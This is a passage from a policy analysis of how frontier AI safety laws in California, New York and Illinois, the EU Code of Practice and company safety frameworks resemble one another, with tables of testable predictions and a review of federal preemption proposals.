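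CSIS suggests that New York's shift, and a similar one in a Massachusetts bill, may reflect a "lock-in effect" that began when California settled on its final text. But lock-in usually refers to the difficulty of leaving a rule, and these states were adopting one. SB 53 was more like a focal point, an obvious choice for lawmakers who wanted a text that had already passed a governor's review. New York could also drop its own text very easily because nobody had started to comply with it. The episode is therefore evidence of how strongly a template can attract drafters, but hardly any evidence of how hard it would be for the same states to change a law that companies had followed for five years.

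### Illinois's additions

The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, presented Illinois's SB 315 as part of a push by states for a national framework in the absence of federal rules. Before signing it, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the act as modelled largely on the California and New York laws and as the first to require independent safety audits.

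Where the two earlier laws differ, Illinois's drafters mostly took the stricter version. The 72-hour deadline, the ownership statement and the higher fines come from New York, and the employee protections come from California. But New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten topics, and Illinois left those two words out.

Illinois's most important addition is an annual audit, which starts in 2028. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor to check whether they have complied with the framework and transparency rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The audit report must describe any significant departures from the rules and assess the developer's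 internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The enacted act fines only developers, although CSIS warns that auditors could face penalties too.

Lawmakers in the other two states had tried something similar. SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement. According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but this was removed after fierce opposition. Illinois lawmakers succeeded in making their law stricter and left the definitions alone, which might suggest that the common core resists change, but might equally show that requirements are easy to add.

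The second interpretation has better support. An audit, like a new test, doesn't conflict with any other state's rule, so Illinois gets the benefit it wants even if no other state follows.

We still don't know whether the core resists change, because the enacted text doesn't show whether anyone in Illinois tried to alter the shared definitions. CSIS mentions another Illinois bill, HB 3506, which would have covered developers based partly on whether they had spent $100 million. Illinois instead enacted the bill with the common definition. That fits the idea of a resistant core, but HB 3506 may have failed for other reasons, such as its sponsor having too few allies.

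A state acting alone can probably add a duty more easily than it can replace a shared definition. Dropping or relaxing a shared duty may be easy to vote for, but it would change little. If Illinois relaxed its reporting deadline to 15 days, developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours. The common rules could therefore become stricter over time as states add duties, while the shared definitions stay the same.

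The audits may also affect the other states. Because developers must publish the results, Californians can read them without a law of their own. California's lawmakers may then see less need for an audit requirement, or they may find it easier to pass one because the companies already pay for audits. In either case, the audits will create a profession that builds its methods around the ten topics of a framework and so has a reason to resist changes to those topics.

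### Recognition clauses

All three laws contain a recognition clause, under which a developer can satisfy a state rule by meeting a federal one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the steps. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are about as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as having complied as long as it does. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it has violated state law.

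In California and New York, the clause on federal standards applies only to incident reporting. New York also requires a copy of each report when the developer sends it to the federal authorities. Under Illinois's wider clause, a developer that meets the designated federal standard counts as complying with every part of the act that the standard covers. Morrison Foerster reads this as including the framework and audit duties. Illinois will designate a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits about as strict as the state's.

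Because of these conditions, the states may not all be able to recognize the same federal rule. California could accept a federal rule that required developers to report incidents within seven days, since its own deadline is 15 days. New York and Illinois probably couldn't, because their deadlines are 72 hours. Illinois also could not accept a federal rule that didn't require audits, even one with a one-day deadline.

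The recognition clauses make it easier for all three states to follow federal rules. If the federal government adopted a strict reporting rule, state agencies could accept it without legislative amendments, and no state would have to act before the others. But none of the clauses lets compliance with another state's law, or with the European Code, count as compliance at home, so they are not converters between the governments that share the common text. If California redefined a frontier model, New York's clause would not let a developer satisfy New York law by complying with California's.

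Morrison Foerster also sees a legal motive. By making room for federal standards in advance, the states make courts less likely to find their laws incompatible with a future federal law. If that was the purpose, it makes sense that the clauses are narrow, since the states were protecting their laws rather than preparing to abandon them.

### Nine instruments compared

CSIS compared six American state bills with the safety chapter of the European Code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for lawmakers. The state bills were SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In all nine, a developer has to write a safety framework, assess its models' risks, reduce those risks and publish at least part of the framework. Nearly all also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft.

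They disagree about what to cover:

- **Who has duties.** SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out computing power. Most of the others cover developers alone.
- **Which models.** The EU sets its threshold at a tenth of the American one, and its AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. The Michigan bill depends on what a developer has spent.
- **Which risks.** The EU includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and the state bills don't.
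- **How much harm.** The American bills concern disasters with dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. In Europe, a single death or serious harm to the environment counts as a serious incident.

As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the European rules cover about six times as many models as the American ones. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

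Governments can agree more easily on how to govern than on what to govern. A duty to write a framework leaves the difficult decisions to the company. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Governments that would disagree about how much danger is acceptable can therefore adopt the same duty. Such a law should also be easier to keep for a long time, because a company can change its framework every year without the law changing.

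The choice of instruments also affects the finding. CSIS set out to compare frameworks for the developers of frontier models, and included Anthropic's because the company meant it as a model for legislation. A comparison that included liability laws or government licensing would have found less agreement on method. The three enacted state laws, however, hardly differ in what they cover. Most of the differences in coverage are between the American states and the EU, or come from bills that never became law.

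### Shared experts or company preferences

Instead of a Brussels effect, CSIS describes what it calls coevolution, in which the same people worked on several texts at once. Besides Yoshua Bengio, it names the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the European Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after Newsom's veto. State lawmakers coordinated with one another, and some of the civil society groups that worked on both the Code and the state bills had the same funders. Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so lawmakers everywhere heard from the same ones. CSIS adds that the first influential text was Biden's executive order, not a European one.

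The shared experts are well documented, and they explain how one idea could appear on both sides of the Atlantic within months, but they don't rule out European influence. An expert who has spent a year on the European Code may bring its ideas to Sacramento, and the Code was final two months before SB 53. To tell who influenced whom, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts and see where each idea appeared first. CSIS's evidence does count against the version of the Brussels effect in which companies that have adapted to EU law lobby for the same law at home. In California, the industry groups on record mostly lobbied against the bill.

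Another explanation is that lawmakers proposed many different rules and companies' opposition removed the strict ones. The California committee's account of SB 53 is unusually direct evidence for this. Besides dropping the audits, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers and excluded contractors from whistleblower protections. New York dropped its ban on risky releases, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has revived SB 1047's emergency shutdown requirement. CSIS itself observes that the strictest bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

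This explains why the surviving laws are mild, but not why they are so alike. Companies could have accepted many different mild laws, such as one with a threshold of 80 casualties or one with a framework covering seven topics. The identical numbers and phrases show that drafters copied, and the shared experts and lawmakers help explain how they came to use the same text. Company opposition helps explain which text was available to copy by the end of 2025.

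Companies also disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last changes. Industry opposition also doesn't always succeed. Illinois kept its audit requirement, although the industry had helped remove audits elsewhere.

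If company opposition is the main reason the laws are mild, it could also keep them mild even if the states had no trouble coordinating. A legislature that wanted to restore New York's ban on risky releases would face much the same opponents as in 2025, whatever California and Illinois did. If all three states promised to change their laws on the same day, that would not win over those opponents, though it would weaken their argument that companies can't cope with a patchwork of rules.

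## What companies' conduct shows

Companies' opposition helps explain which AI rules became law, and their conduct since then gives some evidence of how the rules might spread and last. In Vogel's and Bradford's accounts, a market with strict rules affects the rest of the world because its suppliers would rather work one way everywhere than keep separate versions. Network effects among companies depend on a similar preference, since a shared law is worth more to a developer that can reuse its work. Whether frontier developers have this preference depends on what a law makes them change.

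### Documents, models and services

A developer can write one safety framework and send the same text to any regulator. A change to the trained model reaches every customer, because a developer normally serves everyone from the same weights. But a developer can change the service around the model, such as its filters or identity checks, for only one country or one type of user.

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, 20 million of them in Europe, and a European rule requires it to check conversations, which costs 50 cents per user a year. Extending the checks to the other 80 million users would cost $40 million a year, while software that applies them only in Europe might cost $2 million, so the developer will probably check only European users' conversations.

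Suppose instead that the rule requires the developer to train the model to refuse certain requests, which costs $5 million regardless of the number of users. Offering a version without this training elsewhere would cost perhaps $3 million a year in testing and maintenance, so the developer gives everyone the trained model. It would keep two versions only if the training reduced sales elsewhere by more than $3 million a year, for example because the model also refused legitimate questions from biologists.

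| Duty | Where it applies | Can the developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | three states; a summary in the EU if needed | no, anyone can read it |
| Report incidents | three states and the EU | yes, it reports only where the law requires |
| Pass a yearly outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 | hardly, the auditor examines company-wide practices |
| Protect the model's weights | EU Code; in the states, as the framework promises | no, a thief needs only one copy |
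| Train the model to be safer | same | only by keeping another version |
| Filter conversations and check users | same | yes |
| Hold back a risky model | same | yes for release, no for development |

The state laws mostly require paperwork and affect the model and the service only through the promises in each developer's framework. The European Code goes further. Signatories must apply suitable safeguards throughout a model's life (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025) and decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025).

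For the California effect, this means the law is easy to copy, but companies have little reason to campaign for other states to copy it. Vogel's exporters wanted a strict law at home partly so that they could make one product instead of two. A frontier developer already has a single framework, which people in Ohio can read without an Ohio law. The developer might still want a law that binds its rivals.

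The Brussels effect should be strongest for training and security and weakest for filters. But the Code mostly lets developers choose how to reduce a risk, so a company that wants to limit the Code's effects to Europe can often use a filter.

### One framework for several laws

The main American developers have each published one framework for all markets, rather than separate ones for California and Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, serves as both its Californian framework and its public summary under the European Code. It uses the term "systemic risks" for the risks in both sets of rules. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the Code covers and the state laws do not.

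OpenAI makes some commitments that apply only in Europe. It promises to update its reports on models covered by the EU AI Act if new evidence undermines its reasons for considering their risks acceptable. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the Code, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. An American company is responsible for complying with California's law.

Manipulation is also the risk for which OpenAI's plans are least developed. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is part of the service, so OpenAI could probably limit much of it to Europe. A European idea now appears in a document that covers models sold everywhere, but this doesn't show that Americans get the same protection.

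xAI's frameworks changed more. xAI (2025) wrote its December version to comply with California's law and divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June, about a month before the EU could begin to impose fines, with a version that follows the Code's steps and adds manipulation. The timing and the footnotes to the Code make this the clearest sign of a Brussels effect on a company's documents.

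The new version covers more risks but makes fewer commitments that outsiders can measure. In December, xAI promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The June version sets no such limits in its sections on those risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy separate from the document they wrote for regulators. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced a framework for complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it thinks companies ought to do. Google, which updated its framework in April 2026, uses a single document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary from the research institute GovAI, welcomes this approach and argues that Anthropic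 and OpenAI did not need to separate the two documents.

Meta also has one framework for all its most advanced models, whether it publishes the weights or keeps them private. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes a new section on loss of control but mentions no law.

The first frontier AI safety policy appeared in September 2023, before any law required one, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The laws therefore can't explain why the policies exist, though they may explain the recent revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published fuller policies as American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds,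 independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Companies copying companies

The frameworks also share wording. xAI's June definition of manipulation risk is identical to the one in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten weeks earlier. xAI's statement that its view of the remaining risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm" also appears in OpenAI's framework. xAI's drafters may have copied these passages, or the companies may share advisers or an older source.

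Anyone can also start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based mainly on the European Code. Each published framework makes the next one easier to write, which is a source of increasing returns. This doesn't mean companies would struggle to leave the common text, because if the laws changed, one company or nonprofit could draft a new version for the others to copy.

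A company's reasons to keep safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Google writes that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. When judging whether a model is safe enough to release, Google also considers whether equally capable models with few protections are already available, since its own model would then add little risk.

That reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, one careless rival can lower the standard for all of them without anyone breaking a promise. SB 53 holds developers to their frameworks, and a framework with this exception permits the lower standard. This cooperation problem resembles the one in bank capital regulation, where the common method survived while governments were tempted to require less capital.

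### Who signed the Code

The Code is voluntary, so signatures give some evidence of what companies will accept. In July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they would sign, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). Google and Microsoft had also signed by August, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

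Some companies had to change little to sign the Code. Anthropic wrote that the Code's required frameworks build on its own policy. xAI's partial signature is more informative, because it accepted the chapter closest to American practice and rejected the copyright rules, which have no counterpart in the state laws. Meta refused to sign but stayed in the European market, since a company can show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

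Companies outside this group had done less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' safety practices with the Code. It listed frameworks for the five American developers but none for China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, had promised one at Seoul. SB 53 was not yet in force and the EU could not yet impose fines, but the hope of selling in California or Europe had evidently not been enough to persuade those three companies to adopt frameworks.

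### Dividing access

A company may also respond to a strict rule by withholding its product from the market that imposes it. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide, as Ito and colleagues note. But in 2024 Apple withheld its new AI features from iPhones in the EU, blaming European competition law, and released them there the following year. Making a separate phone for one market is expensive, while software can check where a phone is and switch a feature off.

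AI developers have done the same. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta published the weights of image-interpreting models under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. The EU market was evidently not large enough to make these companies apply EU rules everywhere, or launch there at the same time as elsewhere.

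These disputes concerned privacy, competition and unpredictable regulation rather than the frontier safety duties, and Apple's and Google's delays were temporary. They are good evidence that companies can divide access by country, but weaker evidence that the Code will lead them to do so, partly because publishing a framework is much easier than redesigning a product to satisfy a privacy regulator.

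Companies also give different customers different levels of access. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Under its June framework, xAI may reserve a model's full abilities for trusted partners and government agencies, and may offer different features to businesses and mobile app users.

On 12 June 2026 the US government went further and issued an export control directive that barred people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and from Anthropic's Fable, as CSIS reports. Access to a model therefore isn't inherently global, and a government can divide it by citizenship as well as by location. A company would find it harder to restrict access by citizenship voluntarily, since an internet address roughly indicates a user's location but not their nationality. A company that can't check citizenship may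 have to withdraw a model from many people entitled to use it.

This weakens the Brussels effect on release decisions. A developer that judged a model's manipulation risk too high under the Code could withhold the model from Europe and sell it elsewhere. The state laws are harder to avoid this way, because many developers are in California and withholding a model from one state would also mean losing customers there.

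### A forecast from 2022

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined these questions in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before any of the frontier AI laws existed. They studied the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. They concluded that companies and other countries' laws were both likely to follow parts of the EU's rules. They thought large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing whom to hire, were especially likely to do so.

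Their reasoning depended partly on when in a system's development a company must make a change. Separate versions cost more if they have to diverge early, for example because the rules govern training data, than if the company can add a feature at the end. By the same reasoning, requirements on training should spread more than requirements to add filters.

The part of the forecast about high-risk systems is still untested. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies are unlikely to have adopted these rules worldwide before the rules bind them in Europe.

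For frontier models, the forecast has been fairly accurate about companies' documents. OpenAI and xAI now use the Code's concepts in frameworks that cover models sold everywhere. The forecast has been less accurate about other countries' laws, or at least the evidence is unclear, because the American and European rules drew on many of the same people and on earlier American policy. Anderljung became one of those people, and a copy of the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), lists him as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. His role doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it illustrates how expertise moved between analysis and drafting without market pressure.

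### The cost of changing course

Companies help lock in a rule only if they have invested so much in it that they would resist a better one. Documents are unlikely to require that much investment. Google has published four versions of its framework in under two years, xAI rewrote its own within six months, and OpenAI plans to assess its framework at least once a year whether or not the law changes. A new definition would add to work these companies already do regularly.

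A change in which models the law covers should also disrupt companies less than it might seem. OpenAI notes that its voluntary policy, unlike the document it wrote for regulators, doesn't depend on legal thresholds of computing power. If those thresholds changed, its technical staff could keep running much the same tests while its lawyers updated the list of covered models.

Official cost estimates for the frontier duties are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Frontier developers face different duties and pay their staff more, so their costs could be much higher.

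But even a cost of €33 million, a hundred times the upper estimate, would be less than 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning €5 billion a year. For a developer earning €500 million, about the level at which the heaviest American duties begin, it would be nearly 7 percent. Developers would have to repeat only part of the work after a change in the law. Lock-in through paperwork is therefore implausible for the largest developers and somewhat more plausible for the smallest ones covered.

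Stricter rules could cost a company far more than differing ones. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $417 million a month. If a new safety test delayed a model and the developer lost a fifth of one month's revenue, the loss would be about $83 million. So a company that complains about differing state laws may be worried mainly about the strictest one.

Fines also give companies more reason to watch Brussels than Sacramento. California can fine a company up to $1 million, while breaking most of the AI Act's duties can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Fine, *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*). For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum is €150 million.

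Outside audits may eventually create larger switching costs, but Illinois's requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so a change made before then would make few audit contracts obsolete. Auditors would also have more to lose than developers, because a developer can hire another firm but a specialist auditor might lose its main source of income.

### Opposing different rules and opposing stricter ones

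OpenAI has argued against differing rules. Lehane (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom on the company's behalf in August 2025, in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. OpenAI had already said it would sign the Code, which is stricter than SB 53 in several respects, so avoiding strict rules can't have been its only aim.

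The letter doesn't prove that OpenAI cared only about consistency, however. Under its proposal, a developer could have satisfied California through the federal agreement alone, without accepting the Code, and such agreements need not require developers to publish anything. California enacted SB 53 seven weeks after the letter without recognizing the Code. OpenAI then met both sets of rules, largely with one document, although its letter had suggested that doing so would be burdensome.

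Meta objected to the Code's content, complaining of legal uncertainties and of measures that it said went far beyond the AI Act. If every country had adopted the Code, the differences between jurisdictions would have disappeared, but Meta's objection to the content would have remained.

Anthropic takes a third position and wants the duty to have a framework to be permanent but the framework's contents to remain easy to change. It endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the state law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. It also wants a federal law so that the rules are the same across the country, but it asked Congress not to lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense.

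These positions affect how long the common rules last. A company that mainly dislikes differences between states has a reason to oppose any departure from the shared text, even one that relaxes it, while a company that mainly dislikes strictness would welcome a laxer rule in one state. If the second attitude is more common, companies will resist improvements that add duties, but they will do little to stop states from weakening the existing text.

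## Evidence that would tell the mechanisms apart

Suppose ten more states adopt California's text over the next three years and none of them changes it. Companies that dislike differences between states might have caused this. It might also have happened because every sponsor consulted the same experts, or because three years was too short for anyone to reopen the law. To choose between these explanations, researchers need events that are likely under one and unlikely under another.

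### Seven explanations

At least seven explanations of the similar and so far stable laws are plausible:

- **Coordination among regulators.** State agencies gain by matching one another, for example because they can compare incident reports.
- **Savings for companies.** A developer can satisfy several identical laws with one compliance programme, and lawmakers care about that.
- **Trading up.** Developers that already comply with a strict market's law want their rivals elsewhere to face the same duties.
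- **Learning.** Lawmakers see that a law works in one place and adopt it.
- **Shared advisers.** Lawmakers consult the same experts and campaign groups, who recommend the same text.
- **Fear of federal override.** Congress can cancel state laws, and supporters of doing so complain about a "patchwork". States keep their laws alike to weaken that complaint, or hurry to legislate while they still can.
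- **Newness.** The three states passed their laws within ten months of one another, and nobody has had time to change them.

The null hypothesis is that the laws' texts have stayed alike because they are new, and evidence for any other explanation has to overcome it. So far nothing contradicts it, since New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027. But it doesn't explain how the texts became alike.

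More than one explanation can hold at once. New York may have copied California's text because advisers recommended it, and may keep the text because developers would object to two different laws. The tables below therefore cover spread and persistence separately, and the correct explanation may differ between them.

### Predictions about spread

| Explanation | Who adopts next | Which clauses they copy |
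|---|---|---|
| Coordination among regulators | states whose agencies want to pool reports with the first three | definitions and reporting rules, but not the legislature's findings |
| Savings for companies | states where developers have influence | clauses that cost developers money when they differ, but not the findings |
| Trading up | states and countries whose own companies already comply with a strict law | strict duties that burden rivals |
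| Learning | similar states, once they can see results | clauses that have worked |
| Shared advisers | states whose sponsors consult the same people | whole passages, including findings and mistakes |
| Fear of federal override | states that want to act before Congress does | definitions, and clauses that help a law survive in court |
| Newness | no prediction | no prediction |

Clauses that don't affect compliance costs are especially useful for telling these mechanisms apart. If lawmakers copy to save companies money, these clauses should vary from state to state, because nobody gains when they match. If lawmakers take whole passages from a template, these clauses should match as closely as the rest. The near-identical legislative findings in California's and New York's laws already favour the template explanation in New York's case.

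Which state adopts the law next is also evidence, though weaker. Washington State is home to Microsoft and Amazon, while Vermont has no large AI developer. If Washington adopted the law after its companies lobbied for it, that would fit trading up. If Vermont adopted it on the recommendation of a campaign group that had also worked in Sacramento, that would fit shared advisers.

Timing can help test two of the explanations. Lawmakers can't learn from the results of a duty before anyone has carried it out, so quick adoption counts against learning. Fear of federal override is the only explanation that links adoption to events in Congress, so it predicts a rush of state laws when Congress seems close to an override.

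### Predictions about persistence

| Explanation | If California changes a shared definition | Changes that companies fight | If a court strikes down California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination among regulators | New York and Illinois follow, or all three agree on the change in advance | no prediction; agencies do the resisting | the other two keep matching each other |
| Savings for companies | they follow, at the companies' request | any conflicting change, even a laxer one | companies ask the other two to stay alike |
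| Trading up | they follow a stricter change more readily than a laxer one | laxer rules for rivals | pressure on other states eases, unless the EU supplies it |
| Learning | they follow once the change has worked | no prediction | they keep their laws but repair the flaw the court found |
| Shared advisers | they follow if the same advisers recommend it | no prediction | they keep their text until the advisers offer another |
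| Fear of federal override | they follow while Congress threatens to act, and drift apart afterwards | no prediction; companies cite any difference as a reason for a federal law | they rewrite their laws to avoid the same fate |
| Newness | each decides by its own politics | costly duties, whether or not they match | they carry on as before |

Companies' reactions to a looser rule would reveal more about their motives than their reactions to a stricter one, because nearly every company will oppose a costly new duty, whether or not it cares about uniform rules. If Illinois replaced the shared threshold with a different measure that covered fewer models, only companies that mainly want a single set of rules should object.

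A company's support for a federal law is harder to interpret, because overriding state laws removes both their differences and their strictness. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and which leaked in October. The draft would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, and would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. A company might want such a bill for consistency or for milder rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. A better test would be whether a company supports a federal law that is uniform but stricter than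 any state's.

The last column can distinguish the mechanisms only if the court's reason applies to California alone. If a judge found that federal law left no room for SB 53, the nearly identical laws of New York and Illinois would be in the same danger, and their legislatures might back away from them regardless of which mechanism had kept the texts alike. A ruling on a defect specific to California would be much more informative, because New York and Illinois would still be free to keep or change their laws.

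### Departures as adopters multiply

Coordination among regulators and savings for companies are both forms of increasing returns. Unlike other mechanisms, increasing returns should make departures from the text rarer as more jurisdictions adopt it, other things equal.

The relevant measure is how likely each state is to depart, rather than the total number of departures. Suppose three states share a definition, and each has a 20 percent chance of changing it in a given year. Some years later, twelve states share it, and each has a 10 percent chance. Expected departures have doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, although each state is half as likely to leave.

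Jurisdictions could become less likely to abandon a law for reasons unrelated to the number of adopters. As a law ages, officials get used to it and opponents move on to other issues. Conversely, late adopters may care less about the law than early adopters did and abandon it sooner, which would hide any increasing returns.

Researchers can partly separate increasing returns from the effect of a law's age by comparing clauses within the same laws. States have little reason to match one another's fines, but a good reason to match definitions if differences are costly. Suppose that as the number of adopters rises from three to twelve, a state's yearly chance of changing its fines falls from 20 to 15 percent, and its chance of changing the definition falls from 20 to 5 percent. Age should affect both clauses about equally, so it would explain roughly 5 points of the 15-point fall for the definition.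 The other 10 points would be evidence of increasing returns.

How the rate falls as more states adopt might separate the two forms. A developer's savings probably taper off after a few states, but agencies that pool incident reports might keep benefiting as more states join. If the rate stopped falling after the fifth adopter, savings for companies would be the more likely cause.

### How much one new clause should count

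A state adding a stricter clause doesn't by itself show that nothing holds the common text in place. How strongly it supports one explanation over another depends on how likely it was under each. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a researcher thinks two explanations of why the text has lasted are equally likely. Under "matching", states leave it alone because differences would burden them or developers. Under "newness", nobody has got round to changing it. The researcher thinks a given state has a 50 percent chance of adding a yearly audit within a year if matching is right, and a 60 percent chance if newness is right. Out of 100 cases of each kind, the state would add an audit in 50 matching cases and 60 newness cases. If the state does add one, the researcher's belief in matching should therefore fall to 50 out of 110, or about 45 percent.

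| What the state does within a year | Chance under matching | Chance under newness | Belief in matching, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a stricter duty that conflicts with no other law | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Adopts a stricter definition that conflicts with the shared one | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Leaves the shared definition alone | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Of the two stricter clauses, Illinois's audit requirement does little to distinguish the explanations, because both allow for an audit. A conflicting definition would be strong evidence against matching, because matching should prevent such conflicts.

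A quiet year is weak evidence for matching. Three in a row would raise the researcher's belief in matching to about 77 percent, if each year is independent evidence. That figure assumes a 40 percent chance of a new definition each year under newness. If legislatures rarely reopen recent laws, the chance might be 15 percent, and three quiet years would raise the belief only to about 54 percent. Researchers could estimate this chance beforehand by counting how often the same legislatures amend other laws in their first few years.

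### The dispute over federal override

The fear of federal override is easier to test than most of the other explanations, because the threat has changed several times within a year. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) notes that President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. An executive order followed in December. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge in court state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list objectionable ones. It also put states' broadband funding and other grants at risk, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

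By the middle of June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it would sue any state over an AI law or withhold money. State lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The George Washington University commentary attributes retreats in Colorado, Utah and Texas to the order, so it may still have had some effect. Both accounts can be right if the threat discouraged broad laws, such as those on bias in AI systems, but did little to stop narrower ones. Illinois passed its frontier act almost unanimously, and its sponsor dismissed the threat.

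Congress can override a state law, but an order alone can't. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated models once they were in use, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the clause could reach all three frontier laws.

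The draft also took up ideas from the states. It required large developers to pass an audit twice a year, and it appeared soon after Illinois's legislature passed its own audit requirement. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, says the timing was probably no coincidence. That may be right, but a 269-page bill takes a long time to write, and lawmakers in California and New York had proposed outside audits earlier, so the drafters could have taken the idea from any of the three states.

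Critics objected mainly to the override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping override made it do more harm than good as written. The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The new override covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would address, and left alone state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). This satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. But the California, New York and Illinois laws address catastrophic risk, so the narrower override would still have overridden them.

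*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were discussing another bill that would override state AI laws. By December the direction had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

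| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who evaluates models | independent verification organizations | independent verification organizations | government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule on release | no binding federal safety standards | government approval before release | models must meet federal safety standards |
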